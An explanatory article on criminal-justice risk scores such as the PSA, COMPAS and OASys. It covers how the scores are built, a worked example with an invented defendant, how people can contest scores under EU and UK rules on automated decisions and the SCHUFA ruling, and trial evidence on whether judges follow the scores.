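# Automated decisions and the right to contest them: risk scores in criminal proceedings

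## What is a risk score, and where does it enter a criminal case?

A risk score is a number or band that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date, based on how similar people behaved. Judges, probation officers, parole boards and prison staff in many countries consult these scores when deciding whether to release someone before trial, what sentence to impose, how closely to supervise someone and when to release a prisoner. The scores come from risk assessment tools, which consist of a set of questions, a weight for each answer, and cut-offs that turn a total into a band. Some tools are part of commercial software and use unpublished formulas, while others are short sums that can be done on paper.

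Because these scores can affect a person's liberty, defendants and prisoners have challenged them in court under several kinds of law. European data-protection law restricts some decisions that a machine makes without a person. European human-rights law guarantees a fair hearing, and the US Constitution guarantees due process, meaning fair procedure before the state takes away liberty or property. None of these fits a risk score neatly, because an official usually considers the score along with much else before making the decision. A person's options for contesting a score depend partly on the stage at which it entered the case and partly on which part of it they dispute.

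### From past cases to a band

The basic method, actuarial risk assessment, gives each risk factor a numerical value, weights the values and combines them into a score, according to researchers at the University of Michigan (2023). Insurers price policies in much the same way. The main alternative, structured professional judgement, uses a standard framework but leaves the estimate to the assessor. Some jurisdictions use both.

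Developers of an actuarial tool begin with a large set of closed cases in which they know who missed court or was arrested again. They look for facts, available at the time of the original decision, that were more common among those people than among the rest, and drop the facts that add little to the prediction. They weight each remaining fact by the strength of its link with the outcome. A person's weights are added up, and the developers divide the range of totals into bands. Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropic organisation, built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for bail decisions, from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The finished tool has nine factors.

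The outcome a risk score predicts is always a recorded event, which is not quite the same thing as a crime. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), defines a "new criminal arrest" in its *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) as any arrest or summons during pretrial release for an offence that could carry jail. A conviction is not necessary. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool, also predicts arrests. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) defines the tool's two adult risk scales as the likelihood of arrest for a violent or a non-violent felony within three years. Policing therefore affects the prediction, because if police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, people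 who behave alike will look different in the data.

Some factors are fixed, such as age at first arrest or past convictions, and others can change, such as employment or drug use. The Michigan manual compares them to the risk factors for a heart attack, where people can't change their age or family history but can stop smoking. The COMPAS risk scales depend mostly on fixed factors, so a person who finds work and stops using drugs may see their risk score change less than they expect. The changeable factors matter more for a separate set of "needs" scales, which staff use to choose programmes and supervision conditions. The PSA has no employment or education factor, but a missed hearing counts for less over time. It adds two points to the failure-to-appear score if it happened within the past two years, and one point if it is older.

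COMPAS ranks people in deciles, or tenths of a comparison group, and Michigan's reports then show the result as low, medium or high. The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe and now equivant, explained in its *FAQ Document* (2012) that an agency could choose among comparison groups when it set up the software, including jail populations, prison inmates and people under community supervision. In Michigan the risk scales also compared men with men and women with women. The same answers can put a person in a different decile depending on the comparison group, and a reader who sees only the word "high" can't tell which group was used.

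A risk band gives a failure rate for a group, but it does not identify which members will fail. If 40 of every 100 people in a tool's top band miss court, the other 60 are false positives, people scored as high risk who do not go on to reoffend or miss court. The tool can therefore be right about the group's rate while the high-risk label is wrong for most of the people in it. Scotland's Risk Management Authority, in *RATED* (2019), concluded that every type of risk instrument has this weakness when an assessor relies on it alone to judge an individual, and recommended combining actuarial tools with structured professional judgement.

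The score also leaves out some facts about the individual. COMPAS excludes the current offence from its violence scale because it is generally a poor predictor of future violence. The Michigan manual acknowledges that, for this reason, people convicted of sexual assault or domestic violence sometimes score as low risk even when their behaviour has been severe or chronic. It advises staff to add a specialist tool in such cases.

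### From arrest to parole

Risk scores first enter a criminal case at the bail decision. After an arrest, a member of staff completes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from court and criminal records, without using anything the person reports in an interview. The PSA gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent arrest. According to the current guide, *How the PSA Works*, each locality must also write a release conditions matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions such as supervision. The judge still makes the decision and, according to Fresno County's leaflet *Public Safety Assessment*, considers the score alongside the arguments of prosecutor and defence counsel and the person's circumstances. The PSA is still in use in 2026, and its owners publish a map of the states and counties that use it.

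After a conviction, a US judge usually receives a presentence report, a background report on the convicted person, often with a risk score attached. Michigan's corrections department has completed a COMPAS assessment alongside every such report since February 2014. It says it used the results to plan supervision, not to recommend prison or probation. In a Kalamazoo County pilot covering almost 350 reports, both judges wrote that the assessment had not changed their sentences but had helped them match probation terms to the person. Another common tool at this stage is the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory-Revised), a questionnaire that probation officers complete through an interview. In *Malenchik* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in deciding how a person serves a sentence, but not as an aggravating circumstance. equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments* catalogue lists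 COMPAS, a revised version called COMPAS-R, and the LSI-R.

On probation, the score sets the intensity of supervision. Michigan's staff used a matrix to turn a person's violent and non-violent scores into a supervision level. According to the manual, this is because intensive programmes can make low-risk people more likely to reoffend, as a study of 13,676 people in Ohio found after a residential programme.

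Prison and probation services in England and Wales both use the Offender Assessment System (OASys). The Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018, last updated February 2026) tells prisoners that the assessment combines an interview with a self-assessment questionnaire, and that staff base the sentence plan on the result. OASys also includes statistical predictors. According to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, the predictors for general and violent reoffending start from an older score, OGRS 3, and add staff's answers on matters such as accommodation, employability, temper control and attitudes.

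OASys is still in use, but the Ministry of Justice is replacing it with a service called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths. The new service's sentence-plan component went live nationally in April 2026, according to the UK government's *Prisons and probation* progress page. In August the ministry awarded a contract worth about £19 million, running to August 2029, to build more of the service, according to D3 Tenders' *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project* (2026). If someone challenges an OASys score over the next few years, the tool may change before the case ends.

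Catalonia's prison service introduced RisCanvi in 2009 to inform decisions on prison leave and conditional release. It estimates, among other things, the risk of violence in prison and of violent reoffending after release. US prisons also use predictions to set security levels, which affect how freely prisoners can move and which courses they can join. Michigan scheduled a pilot for December 1, 2026 that feeds continuously updated data into classification reviews (Cartwright 2026, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*). The state expects its predictions of violence to become about 30 per cent more accurate, but it did not explain in its announcement how it had reached that figure.

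The last stage is parole, where a score can help the prisoner. New York's regulation, quoted in the New York Supreme Court's *Green v. Towns* (2024), requires the parole board to "be guided by risk and needs principles", including the prisoner's scores. In a case the New York State courts decided in 2025, the board had refused parole to a man with low COMPAS scores without explaining why it departed from them. He won a new hearing on administrative appeal, but the board refused him again and imposed a 24-month wait instead of the original 18.

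### Scoring one defendant

The PSA's owners publish its weights, so anyone can follow the calculation. Mr Pruitt, an invented defendant, is 30, and police have arrested him for shoplifting and booked him into the county jail. He has one misdemeanour conviction, for which he served ten days. He has also missed one hearing, fourteen months ago in an unrelated case, and the court issued a warrant. The prosecutor later dropped that case, and Mr Pruitt has no other pending charge. The table applies the points for failure to appear from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

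| Factor | Possible points | As first scored | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | no 0, yes 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any prior conviction | no 0, yes 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failures to appear in the past two years | none 0, one 2, two or more 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | no 0, yes 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Band | 1 to 6 | 4 | 2 |

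A total of 0 gives band 1, a total of 1 gives band 2, and 2 gives band 3. Totals of 3 or 4 give band 4, 5 or 6 give band 5, and only 7 gives band 6.

Mr Pruitt missed the hearing because he was in jail that day, serving his ten days. Under the scoring manual, staff must not count a missed hearing when records confirm that the person was in custody. Once someone confirms this in the jail's log, his score drops by two points, which moves him from band 4 to band 2. Whether that changes his release conditions depends on the local matrix.

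The mistake doesn't change his band for new arrest. The misdemeanour conviction adds one point and the missed hearing adds another, but totals of 1 and 2 both fall in band 2. His ten days in jail add nothing, since only sentences of 14 days or more count. How much a wrong entry matters depends on where the person's total sits relative to a cut-off, so the size of the mistake alone is a poor guide.

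If Mr Pruitt had been in hospital on the day of the hearing, the manual would still count his failure to appear, and staff could only pass the explanation to the judge. The failure would also count if no record showed that he had received the summons. If he had missed a single morning in court when two of his cases were due before the same judge, he would have two failures, worth four points. His conviction would bring the total to five points and put him in band 5. In all three situations staff would have scored him correctly, so arguing that the record is wrong would fail. He would have to object to the rule or persuade the judge to give the score less weight.

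### Five things a person might contest

Mr Pruitt's case helps distinguish objections that are easy to confuse. A person can dispute the input data, the arithmetic, the weights, the tool's validity for people like them, or an official's use of the score.

Input data are the facts entered into the tool, like the missed hearing. If a tool draws only on official records, a person who gets to see what staff entered can prove an error fairly easily. Errors are harder to prove with OASys or COMPAS, where some answers come from an interview and others record an assessor's impression of someone's attitudes. A bill in the New York State Senate, *Relates to the use of risk and needs principles in parole decisions* (2025), which was in committee in January 2026, would let prisoners correct verifiable factual mistakes in their assessments before they meet the parole board. It would not obviously help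 a prisoner who thinks an assessor misjudged him.

The arithmetic converts the answers into points and the points into a band. If a clerk mistakenly recorded Mr Pruitt's 3 points as band 3, his lawyer could find the error in a minute using the published table. Without the table, nobody outside the company or agency can check the arithmetic.

A defendant who disputes the weights accepts the facts and the addition but asks why a recent missed hearing should add two points, or why age should count at all. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* notes that the weights are often the least transparent part of a tool. In the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, the defendant could not inspect the COMPAS formula. The vendor, equivant, has since described COMPAS-R as a transparent tool that adds up points, and its *Behind-the-Scenes* account attributes the redesign partly to customers who wanted weights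 that were clear and easy to explain. A defendant can see published weights, but showing that one is wrong takes the underlying data and usually a statistician.

Validation tests whether a tool's predictions hold for the group a person belongs to. A tool built on national data may predict badly in one county, for women, or for an ethnic minority. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opened a dispute of this kind over unequal error rates for Black and white defendants. Validation results also go out of date. In a freedom-of-information reply published by Statewatch, the UK's Ministry of Justice said it had updated the OASys predictor for sexual reoffending after revalidating its tools, so some people had scores from a version the ministry later replaced.

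A correct score from a sound tool can still be used in the wrong decision. The *Loomis* opinion, in FindLaw's text, describes COMPAS as a tool designed to help a corrections department place people, manage them and plan their treatment, and does not include sentencing among those uses. Michigan's corrections department likewise used risk assessment mainly for its own decisions about programmes and placement, until judges began to receive the scores before sentencing. That extension "seems consequential", according to a 2021 statement at the Michigan Supreme Court. A defendant can object that the judge treated a score meant for planning supervision as evidence about how long to lock someone up, and need not show that the score itself was wrong.

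## When does the law treat a decision as automated?

European data-protection law treats a decision as automated if it is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. Since an official usually makes the final decision when a risk score is used, a defendant or prisoner who wants to rely on these rules has to argue either that the official merely signed off the score, or that the score was in substance the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), known as *SCHUFA* after the credit agency in the case, accepted the second argument for credit scores. Whether it also applies in criminal justice is unsettled, and the answer probably depends on how officials use each score.

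### Which law covers police, prisons and courts

The EU has a general data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a separate one for criminal justice, the Law Enforcement Directive. The Directive covers public authorities that process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or to carry out sentences. These include police, prosecutors, prisons and criminal courts. Which law applies depends on the purpose as well as the body, so a prison's risk scores come under the Directive while its payroll comes under the GDPR. If a probation service passes someone's risk band to a housing office, the housing office must follow the GDPR when using it.

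The GDPR binds organisations directly, whereas member states had to write the Directive into national law by May 2018. Spain did so only in 2021, after the Court of Justice had fined it €15 million for the delay. A Catalan prisoner who wants to contest a RisCanvi score would therefore normally rely on the Spanish statute, read in the light of the Directive.

The Directive applies to criminal courts, but two of its provisions change how a person can enforce it there. Article 45 exempts courts from the data-protection regulator's supervision when they act in their judicial capacity, to protect judges' independence. In 2022 the Court of Justice read the matching exemption in the GDPR broadly enough to cover a Dutch court that had let a journalist see case documents, so Article 45 almost certainly covers a judge's use of a risk score in a bail ruling. Article 18 lets states have criminal procedure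 govern the rights to information, access and correction when the data are in a judgment, court record or case file. Article 18 doesn't cover the restriction on automated decisions, which still binds criminal courts. But because the regulator can't intervene, a defendant has to raise that restriction with the court itself or on appeal.

Suppose Mr Pruitt, the invented defendant with a wrongly recorded missed hearing, lived in the EU. While the entry was only in a police database, he could ask the police to correct it and complain to the regulator if they refused. In a state that uses Article 18, once a score based on the entry was in the court file, he would have to ask the judge instead, under the ordinary rules of criminal procedure.

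### The rules on automated decisions

| Rule | What triggers it | When it allows automated decisions | Minimum safeguards | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a way to contest | Yes |
| Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated decision with an adverse legal effect or a significant effect | Authorising law | Human intervention | Yes, through national law |
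| Modernised Convention 108, Article 9 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect, taken without considering the person's views | Authorising law | Set by the authorising law | Not by the end of 2025 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | By default, with limits for sensitive data | Information, representations, human intervention, a way to contest | Yes, since February 2026 |
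| UK Data Protection Act 2018, sections 50A to 50D (law enforcement) | As above, if the effect is adverse | By default, with limits for sensitive data | As above, with exemptions | Yes, since February 2026 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the EU treated this as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody has objected. A bank or an employer may be able to use the exceptions for contracts and consent. A national law can also authorise such a decision, but it must contain suitable safeguards. The Court said these must require the organisation to use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccuracies, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination. They must also at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express their point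 of view and challenge the decision. Further limits apply to decisions that use special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

Article 11 of *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) permits less than the GDPR. It has no exception for contracts or consent, which makes sense because a prisoner can rarely refuse freely. Only EU or national law can authorise a solely automated decision, and that law must provide appropriate safeguards. Article 11 names only human intervention as a minimum, a shorter list than the GDPR's. Recital 38, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Directive, adds specific information and the chance to express a view, obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. A recital doesn't create rights by itself, but the Court in *SCHUFA* used the equivalent GDPR recital to determine what an authorising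 law must contain, and it could read recital 38 the same way.

Article 11 also words its threshold differently, covering a decision that has an "adverse legal effect" on a person or "significantly affects" them. If software granted a prisoner early release, the legal effect would be favourable, but the decision would plainly affect him significantly, so on a literal reading Article 11 would still apply.

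One paragraph of Article 11 applies whether or not a decision is automated. It prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of special categories of data. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, so a risk score is profiling even if a judge only consults it. A defendant who could show that a tool discriminated by ethnic origin would therefore not need to show that the tool made the decision. The discrimination would probably be hard to prove, particularly where a tool uses arrests or addresses and never records ethnicity. Sex and criminal record are not special categories, so the paragraph would not cover discrimination based on either.

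Convention 108 is a data-protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The original 1981 text has no rule on automated decisions. A 2018 protocol would add one in Article 9, giving a person the right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This wording would let software take the decision if someone had properly considered the person's views. According to the official explanatory report, the person should be able to show that data are inaccurate before anyone uses them, or that the profile doesn't fit their situation. Mr Pruitt could use the first argument if the missed hearing was a mistake in the records, and the second if he missed it because he was in hospital.

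The right does not apply if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. States may make further exceptions by law for criminal investigations, prosecutions and the execution of sentences, if they are necessary and proportionate. The protocol needed 38 ratifications to take effect and had not received them by the end of 2025. Until it takes effect, a defendant can cite Article 9 as evidence of how European standards are developing, but can't enforce it.

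### The United Kingdom's looser version

The UK kept the EU's rules after Brexit, then relaxed them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and the parallel provisions for law enforcement. The law-enforcement provisions are the relevant ones for OASys, the assessment system used in prisons and probation in England and Wales, because the Ministry of Justice runs it to carry out sentences.

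Previously a police force or prison could not take a significant decision solely by automated means unless a law required or authorised it. Now it can do so by default. These decisions are still restricted if they are based even partly on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The person must then explicitly consent, or a law must require or authorise the decision. A tool that uses only age and criminal record falls outside this restriction, but one that uses answers about mental health or drug treatment probably doesn't.

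Parliament also defined a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so the test could change without a new Act.

When a decision counts as automated, the controller (the body that decides why and how to process the data) must give the person affected the safeguards in the table. A police force or prison can withhold them for listed reasons, including to avoid prejudicing an investigation or the execution of a sentence. It must then have someone meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The law-enforcement provisions cover only adverse effects, so they would apply if software refused early release but not if it granted it.

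### From "solely" to "draws strongly"

Neither the GDPR nor the Directive defines "solely". In guidelines on the GDPR finalised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities said that a person's involvement counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. They considered a decision still solely automated if someone routinely applies a computer-generated profile without any real influence on the outcome. They rejected the most literal reading, under which a single click by an official would take a decision outside the rules. The guidelines don't bind courts, but their test is close to the UK's statutory one.

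Both approaches focus on the last step, where someone acts on a score, but *SCHUFA* concerned the step before it, the calculation of the score. SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates the probability that consumers will repay loans. Like an actuarial risk tool, it bases the estimate on how similar people have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong.

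SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96 per cent, according to Nathan Genicot's legal commentary on the ruling, *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data-protection regulator in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

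The Court of Justice of the EU considered the three conditions in Article 22. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect was significant because, according to the German court, the lender "draws strongly" on the score and the bank almost always refuses a consumer whose score is too low. The Court of Justice held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision.

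The Court chose the wider reading because it saw a risk that Article 22 would be circumvented. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, only the bank would have to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", which it generally wouldn't have. SCHUFA would have that information but wouldn't have to provide it, because its score would be merely preparatory. An organisation could then avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

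A score that counts as a decision is lawful only if one of the exceptions applies. In SCHUFA, the Wiesbaden court doubted that a German law regulating the *use* of probability scores in contracts could authorise their *production*. A criminal-justice statute that requires courts or prisons to consider a risk score, but does not regulate how the score is produced, could raise the same doubt.

The Court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. "Almost all cases" was a finding about German lending, and a score that settled 80 per cent of applications might or might not qualify. Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank treats it as conclusive but not when another treats it as one factor among several. The agency that produces the score must give people information before it processes their data, so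 it would need to know in advance how its clients will use the score.

### Does the ruling reach a criminal risk score?

No prominent ruling by the Court of Justice or a national court has applied *SCHUFA* to a criminal risk score, though a lower-court decision somewhere in the EU could easily have gone unnoticed. There are respectable arguments for and against applying it.

The GDPR and the Directive, which the EU adopted on the same day in April 2016, both restrict "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling". This shared wording supports extending the ruling to the Directive. It would be odd to treat producing a score as a decision when it leads to someone being refused a loan, but as only a preliminary step when it leads to someone losing their liberty. Genicot expects the ruling to matter wherever one body, public or private, uses another's score.

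The gap that worried the Court also exists in criminal cases. A judge who reads "high" in a presentence report usually can't say how the tool reached that rating. If a European probation service bought a tool with a secret formula, like the one in *Loomis*, and gave the result to a judge, the judge would be in much the same position as OQ's bank.

One argument against reading "decision" as broadly in the Directive as in the GDPR is that their recitals differ. The Court based its broad reading partly on recital 71 of the GDPR, under which a decision "may include a measure", and recital 38 of the Directive lacks that phrase. This argument is fairly weak, since the Court also relied on the purpose of the rule.

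The right of access provides a better argument. Much of the gap in protection in *SCHUFA* concerned the GDPR right to information about the logic of an automated decision. The Directive doesn't list this information among the things a person can obtain on request. Calling a criminal risk score a decision would therefore not give the person a right to the same information, although recital 38 does mention an explanation.

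Governments would probably rely mainly on the role of the judge. The minimum safeguard in Article 11 is human intervention, and a defendant at a bail or sentencing hearing already has a judge who listens to both sides and gives reasons, and whose decision can be appealed. OQ had nothing comparable. But a judge can overrule the result without being able to check the score. If the weights are secret, the defence can argue at the hearing that the judge should ignore the score, but cannot show that it is wrong.

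This last disagreement depends on how much the official actually decides, which the "draws strongly" test also measures. That varies between stages of the criminal process. If a European agency routinely set probation supervision from a matrix, as Michigan did, the score would come close to determining the outcome. A *SCHUFA* argument would most likely fail on facts like those of the Kalamazoo County pilot or the New York parole refusal, where the score did not determine the outcome.

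The ruling was designed for cases in which one organisation scores and another decides, as when a pretrial service reports to a judge. It fits less well when a prison service scores its own prisoners and then sets their security level. The gap is smaller there, because the same body holds the formula and makes the decision. A prisoner could argue that the security decision was itself solely automated.

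Genicot's worry about unpredictable uses is less serious in criminal proceedings than in lending. A credit agency has thousands of clients with different policies, whereas a probation service that prepares a report for court knows who will read it and why. The service could find out fairly easily how often the court follows the score.

### Testing the rules on three decisions

Suppose a jail's software releases anyone whose failure-to-appear score is in bands 1 to 3 and holds anyone in bands 4 to 6, with no person involved. These decisions are automated on any reading of EU law. Holding Mr Pruitt, who was wrongly placed in band 4, is unlawful unless national law authorises the decision and gives him at least a right to human intervention. A person who checked the jail's log would correct his score to band 2, and he would be released.

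The intervention helps less if the record is right. If Mr Pruitt had been in hospital that day, a reviewer who could only check the entries would confirm band 4, and only someone with the power to depart from the cut-off could help him. UK data-protection rules would allow the system by default, since none of the Public Safety Assessment's nine factors looks like sensitive data, but he would be entitled to the safeguards. Other law would apply well before this point, because the European Convention on Human Rights requires the authorities to bring anyone held on suspicion of an offence promptly before a judge.

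A clerk can add up the Public Safety Assessment's points by hand. If the clerk then applied the cut-off without exception, the decision would be as rigid as the software's, but Article 11 arguably would not restrict it because no automated processing would be involved. It is clearer that structured professional judgement is not automated, since an assessor forms the estimate.

When an officer must approve every result before it affects release, whether the decision is still solely automated depends on what she does. If she sees only the risk band, cannot change it and approves sixty results an hour, she is only signing off. Her involvement is probably meaningful if she has the file, has time to read it and can depart from the score.

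The officer's agreement with the tool in 95 per cent of cases is compatible with real review, because an officer who looks carefully at the same facts will often reach the same answer. Cases in which the tool had wrong information would be better evidence of whether she reviews the scores. If the jail's log showed that twenty people were in custody on the day they supposedly failed to appear, and she approved all twenty scores, she was doing little to check them. A single prisoner rarely has access to such records, so a regulator or a defence organisation is better placed to bring this kind of challenge.

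Under *SCHUFA*, a challenger could also rely on the agreement rate to argue that the score determined the outcome in almost all cases, whatever the officer was thinking. It's unclear whether that would succeed against an officer who conscientiously reviewed every file. The Court of Justice didn't examine what the bank's staff did with OQ's application, so the ruling gives little guidance on this point. In the UK, the equivalent argument would be made under the statutory test, as a reason to doubt that the officer's involvement was meaningful. UK courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but don't have to follow it.

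The third decision is the most common. A judge hears the prosecutor and defence counsel, reads the score and decides. The judge has the authority to disagree with the score and other information to consider, so the decision is not solely automated under EU or UK rules. To argue otherwise, a defendant would need evidence that judges in that court follow the score nearly every time, and research on how judges use scores is more mixed than enthusiasts or critics tend to suggest. Even then, the defendant would have to persuade the court to extend *SCHUFA* and to find that judges had not really been exercising their own judgment.

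That defendant still has some data-protection rights, because much of the Directive applies to any personal data, however an official uses them. The data must be accurate, and a person can ask for a correction, subject to the rules for court files. Article 7 also requires authorities to distinguish, as far as possible, facts from personal assessments. This could matter for tools like OASys, which combine the two in one number. The EU's AI Act separately regulates some crime risk tools, and its duties don't depend on whether a decision is based solely on automated processing.

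### The United States

US law has no general equivalent to any of these rules. Federal law requires agencies to verify some computer matches independently before cutting a person's benefits, and several states let consumers opt out of certain kinds of profiling by businesses. Neither protection helps a defendant who objects to a score at a bail hearing. American challenges therefore rest mainly on due process, the rules of evidence and state sentencing law. Courts in those cases consider whether a human made the final decision, but defendants have rights even if one did.

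### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a new version of Article 22. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and then lists exceptions. The Commission's version instead allowed organisations to take such decisions, but only in listed cases, which were nearly the same as the current exceptions. The main substantive change was to the exception for contracts. A company could rely on it "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", so a bank would not have to show that it needed a machine to decide.

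AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the proposal as a move away from the general ban. The framing does change, but the words "only where" still forbid everything outside the list. The change in framing could matter in court because the Court of Justice based part of its reasoning in *SCHUFA* on the idea of a prohibition in principle. The EU's data-protection authorities wanted to keep that prohibition, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

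Governments seem to have agreed with them on this point. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomed signs in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council, where member states negotiate, had dropped the change to the article's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) text of May 21, restored the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision but kept a version of the Commission's point about contracts. Under the draft's recital 38 (not the Directive's), a company may automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive.

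Ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on October 21, 2026, five months after that draft, so its wording on Article 22 may differ in detail. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. In June, a draft report by two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft (MLex, 2026, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that.

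Even if the omnibus passes, it won't immediately change the rules for police, prisons or criminal courts. The contract exception is irrelevant to a defendant, who has no contract with the court, and the omnibus does not amend Article 11 of the Directive. The Council of the EU draft leaves the "necessary adaptations" of the Directive until after the GDPR changes are adopted. The adaptations would need a separate proposal and then national legislation.

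## Do judges correct the scores or follow them?

In studies researchers have run in real courts, judges went against the risk tool's recommendation in a quarter to more than half of cases, and seeing the score changed their decisions only modestly. But departing from a score does not necessarily correct it. In Utah and Kentucky, judges who departed from the recommendation usually did so by setting money bail for someone the tool rated as safe enough to release. None of the researchers tested whether judges notice when a score is based on a false entry.

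The rules on automated decisions usually don't apply when a judge makes the decision, so the judge is the defendant's main protection against a bad score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research published mostly between 2010 and 2025 and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) reports that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice. Nearly all the evidence is American, so it is a poor guide to how a Catalan prison board or an English probation officer treats a score.

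### Two ways a judge's review can fail

A judge can defer to a wrong score. Mr Pruitt, the invented defendant, was in band 4 for failure to appear because staff had counted a hearing he missed while in jail. If the judge sets cash bail because of that score, the mistake may keep him in jail. The mistake is also harder to challenge then, because the judge can truthfully say that she considered everything in the file.

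A judge can also override a correct score. Suppose staff had scored Mr Pruitt correctly, in band 2, and the local policy had recommended release without payment. If the judge had set cash bail anyway and Mr Pruitt couldn't pay it, he would have stayed in jail. A right to human intervention would not have helped him, because he would have been better off if software had made the decision.

Some overrides of accurate scores are reasonable. A score can be right about a risk band as a whole while the judge has good grounds to think that this defendant is one of its false positives, or she may think that bail wouldn't change what he does. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four groups by how cash bail would affect them. Some would avoid rearrest whether or not the judge set bail, and some would be rearrested either way. Bail prevents a rearrest in the third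 group and causes one in the fourth. An ordinary risk score estimates only what happens if the judge releases the person without bail, so it can't identify the defendants whom bail would deter.

### Two trials of the same tool

The most recent trial took place in four Utah counties. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases, including only each person's first arrest during the study. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation in randomly selected cases. They made the first bail decision from a file containing the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and any criminal history they chose to look up. There was no hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer for either side could address the judge.

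An earlier trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA at live hearings. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge also had the police statement, and defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

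The table gives the share of cases in which judges went against each kind of recommendation, calculated from the figures in the two papers. "Release" here means release on a promise to return, without paying anything.

| Trial | Did the judge see the score? | Tool recommended release, judge set cash bail | Tool did not recommend release, judge released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | No | 80% | 15% |
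| Utah | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Dane County | No | 15% | 57% |
| Dane County | Yes | 11% | 48% |

Utah judges were much harsher than the tool. They set cash bail in nearly three-quarters of the cases where it recommended release. Dane County judges were more lenient, and released about half the people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. Each place had its own policy for turning scores into recommendations, and Utah's judges decided without a hearing. Either difference could explain some of the contrast. A judge's freedom to depart from the score therefore helps defendants considerably in one county and can hurt them in another.

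In Dane County, judges who did not see the recommendation still decided in line with it in 70 per cent of cases. Showing it to them raised agreement by about 6 percentage points. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a court "draws strongly" on a score, the phrase used in the *SCHUFA* case.

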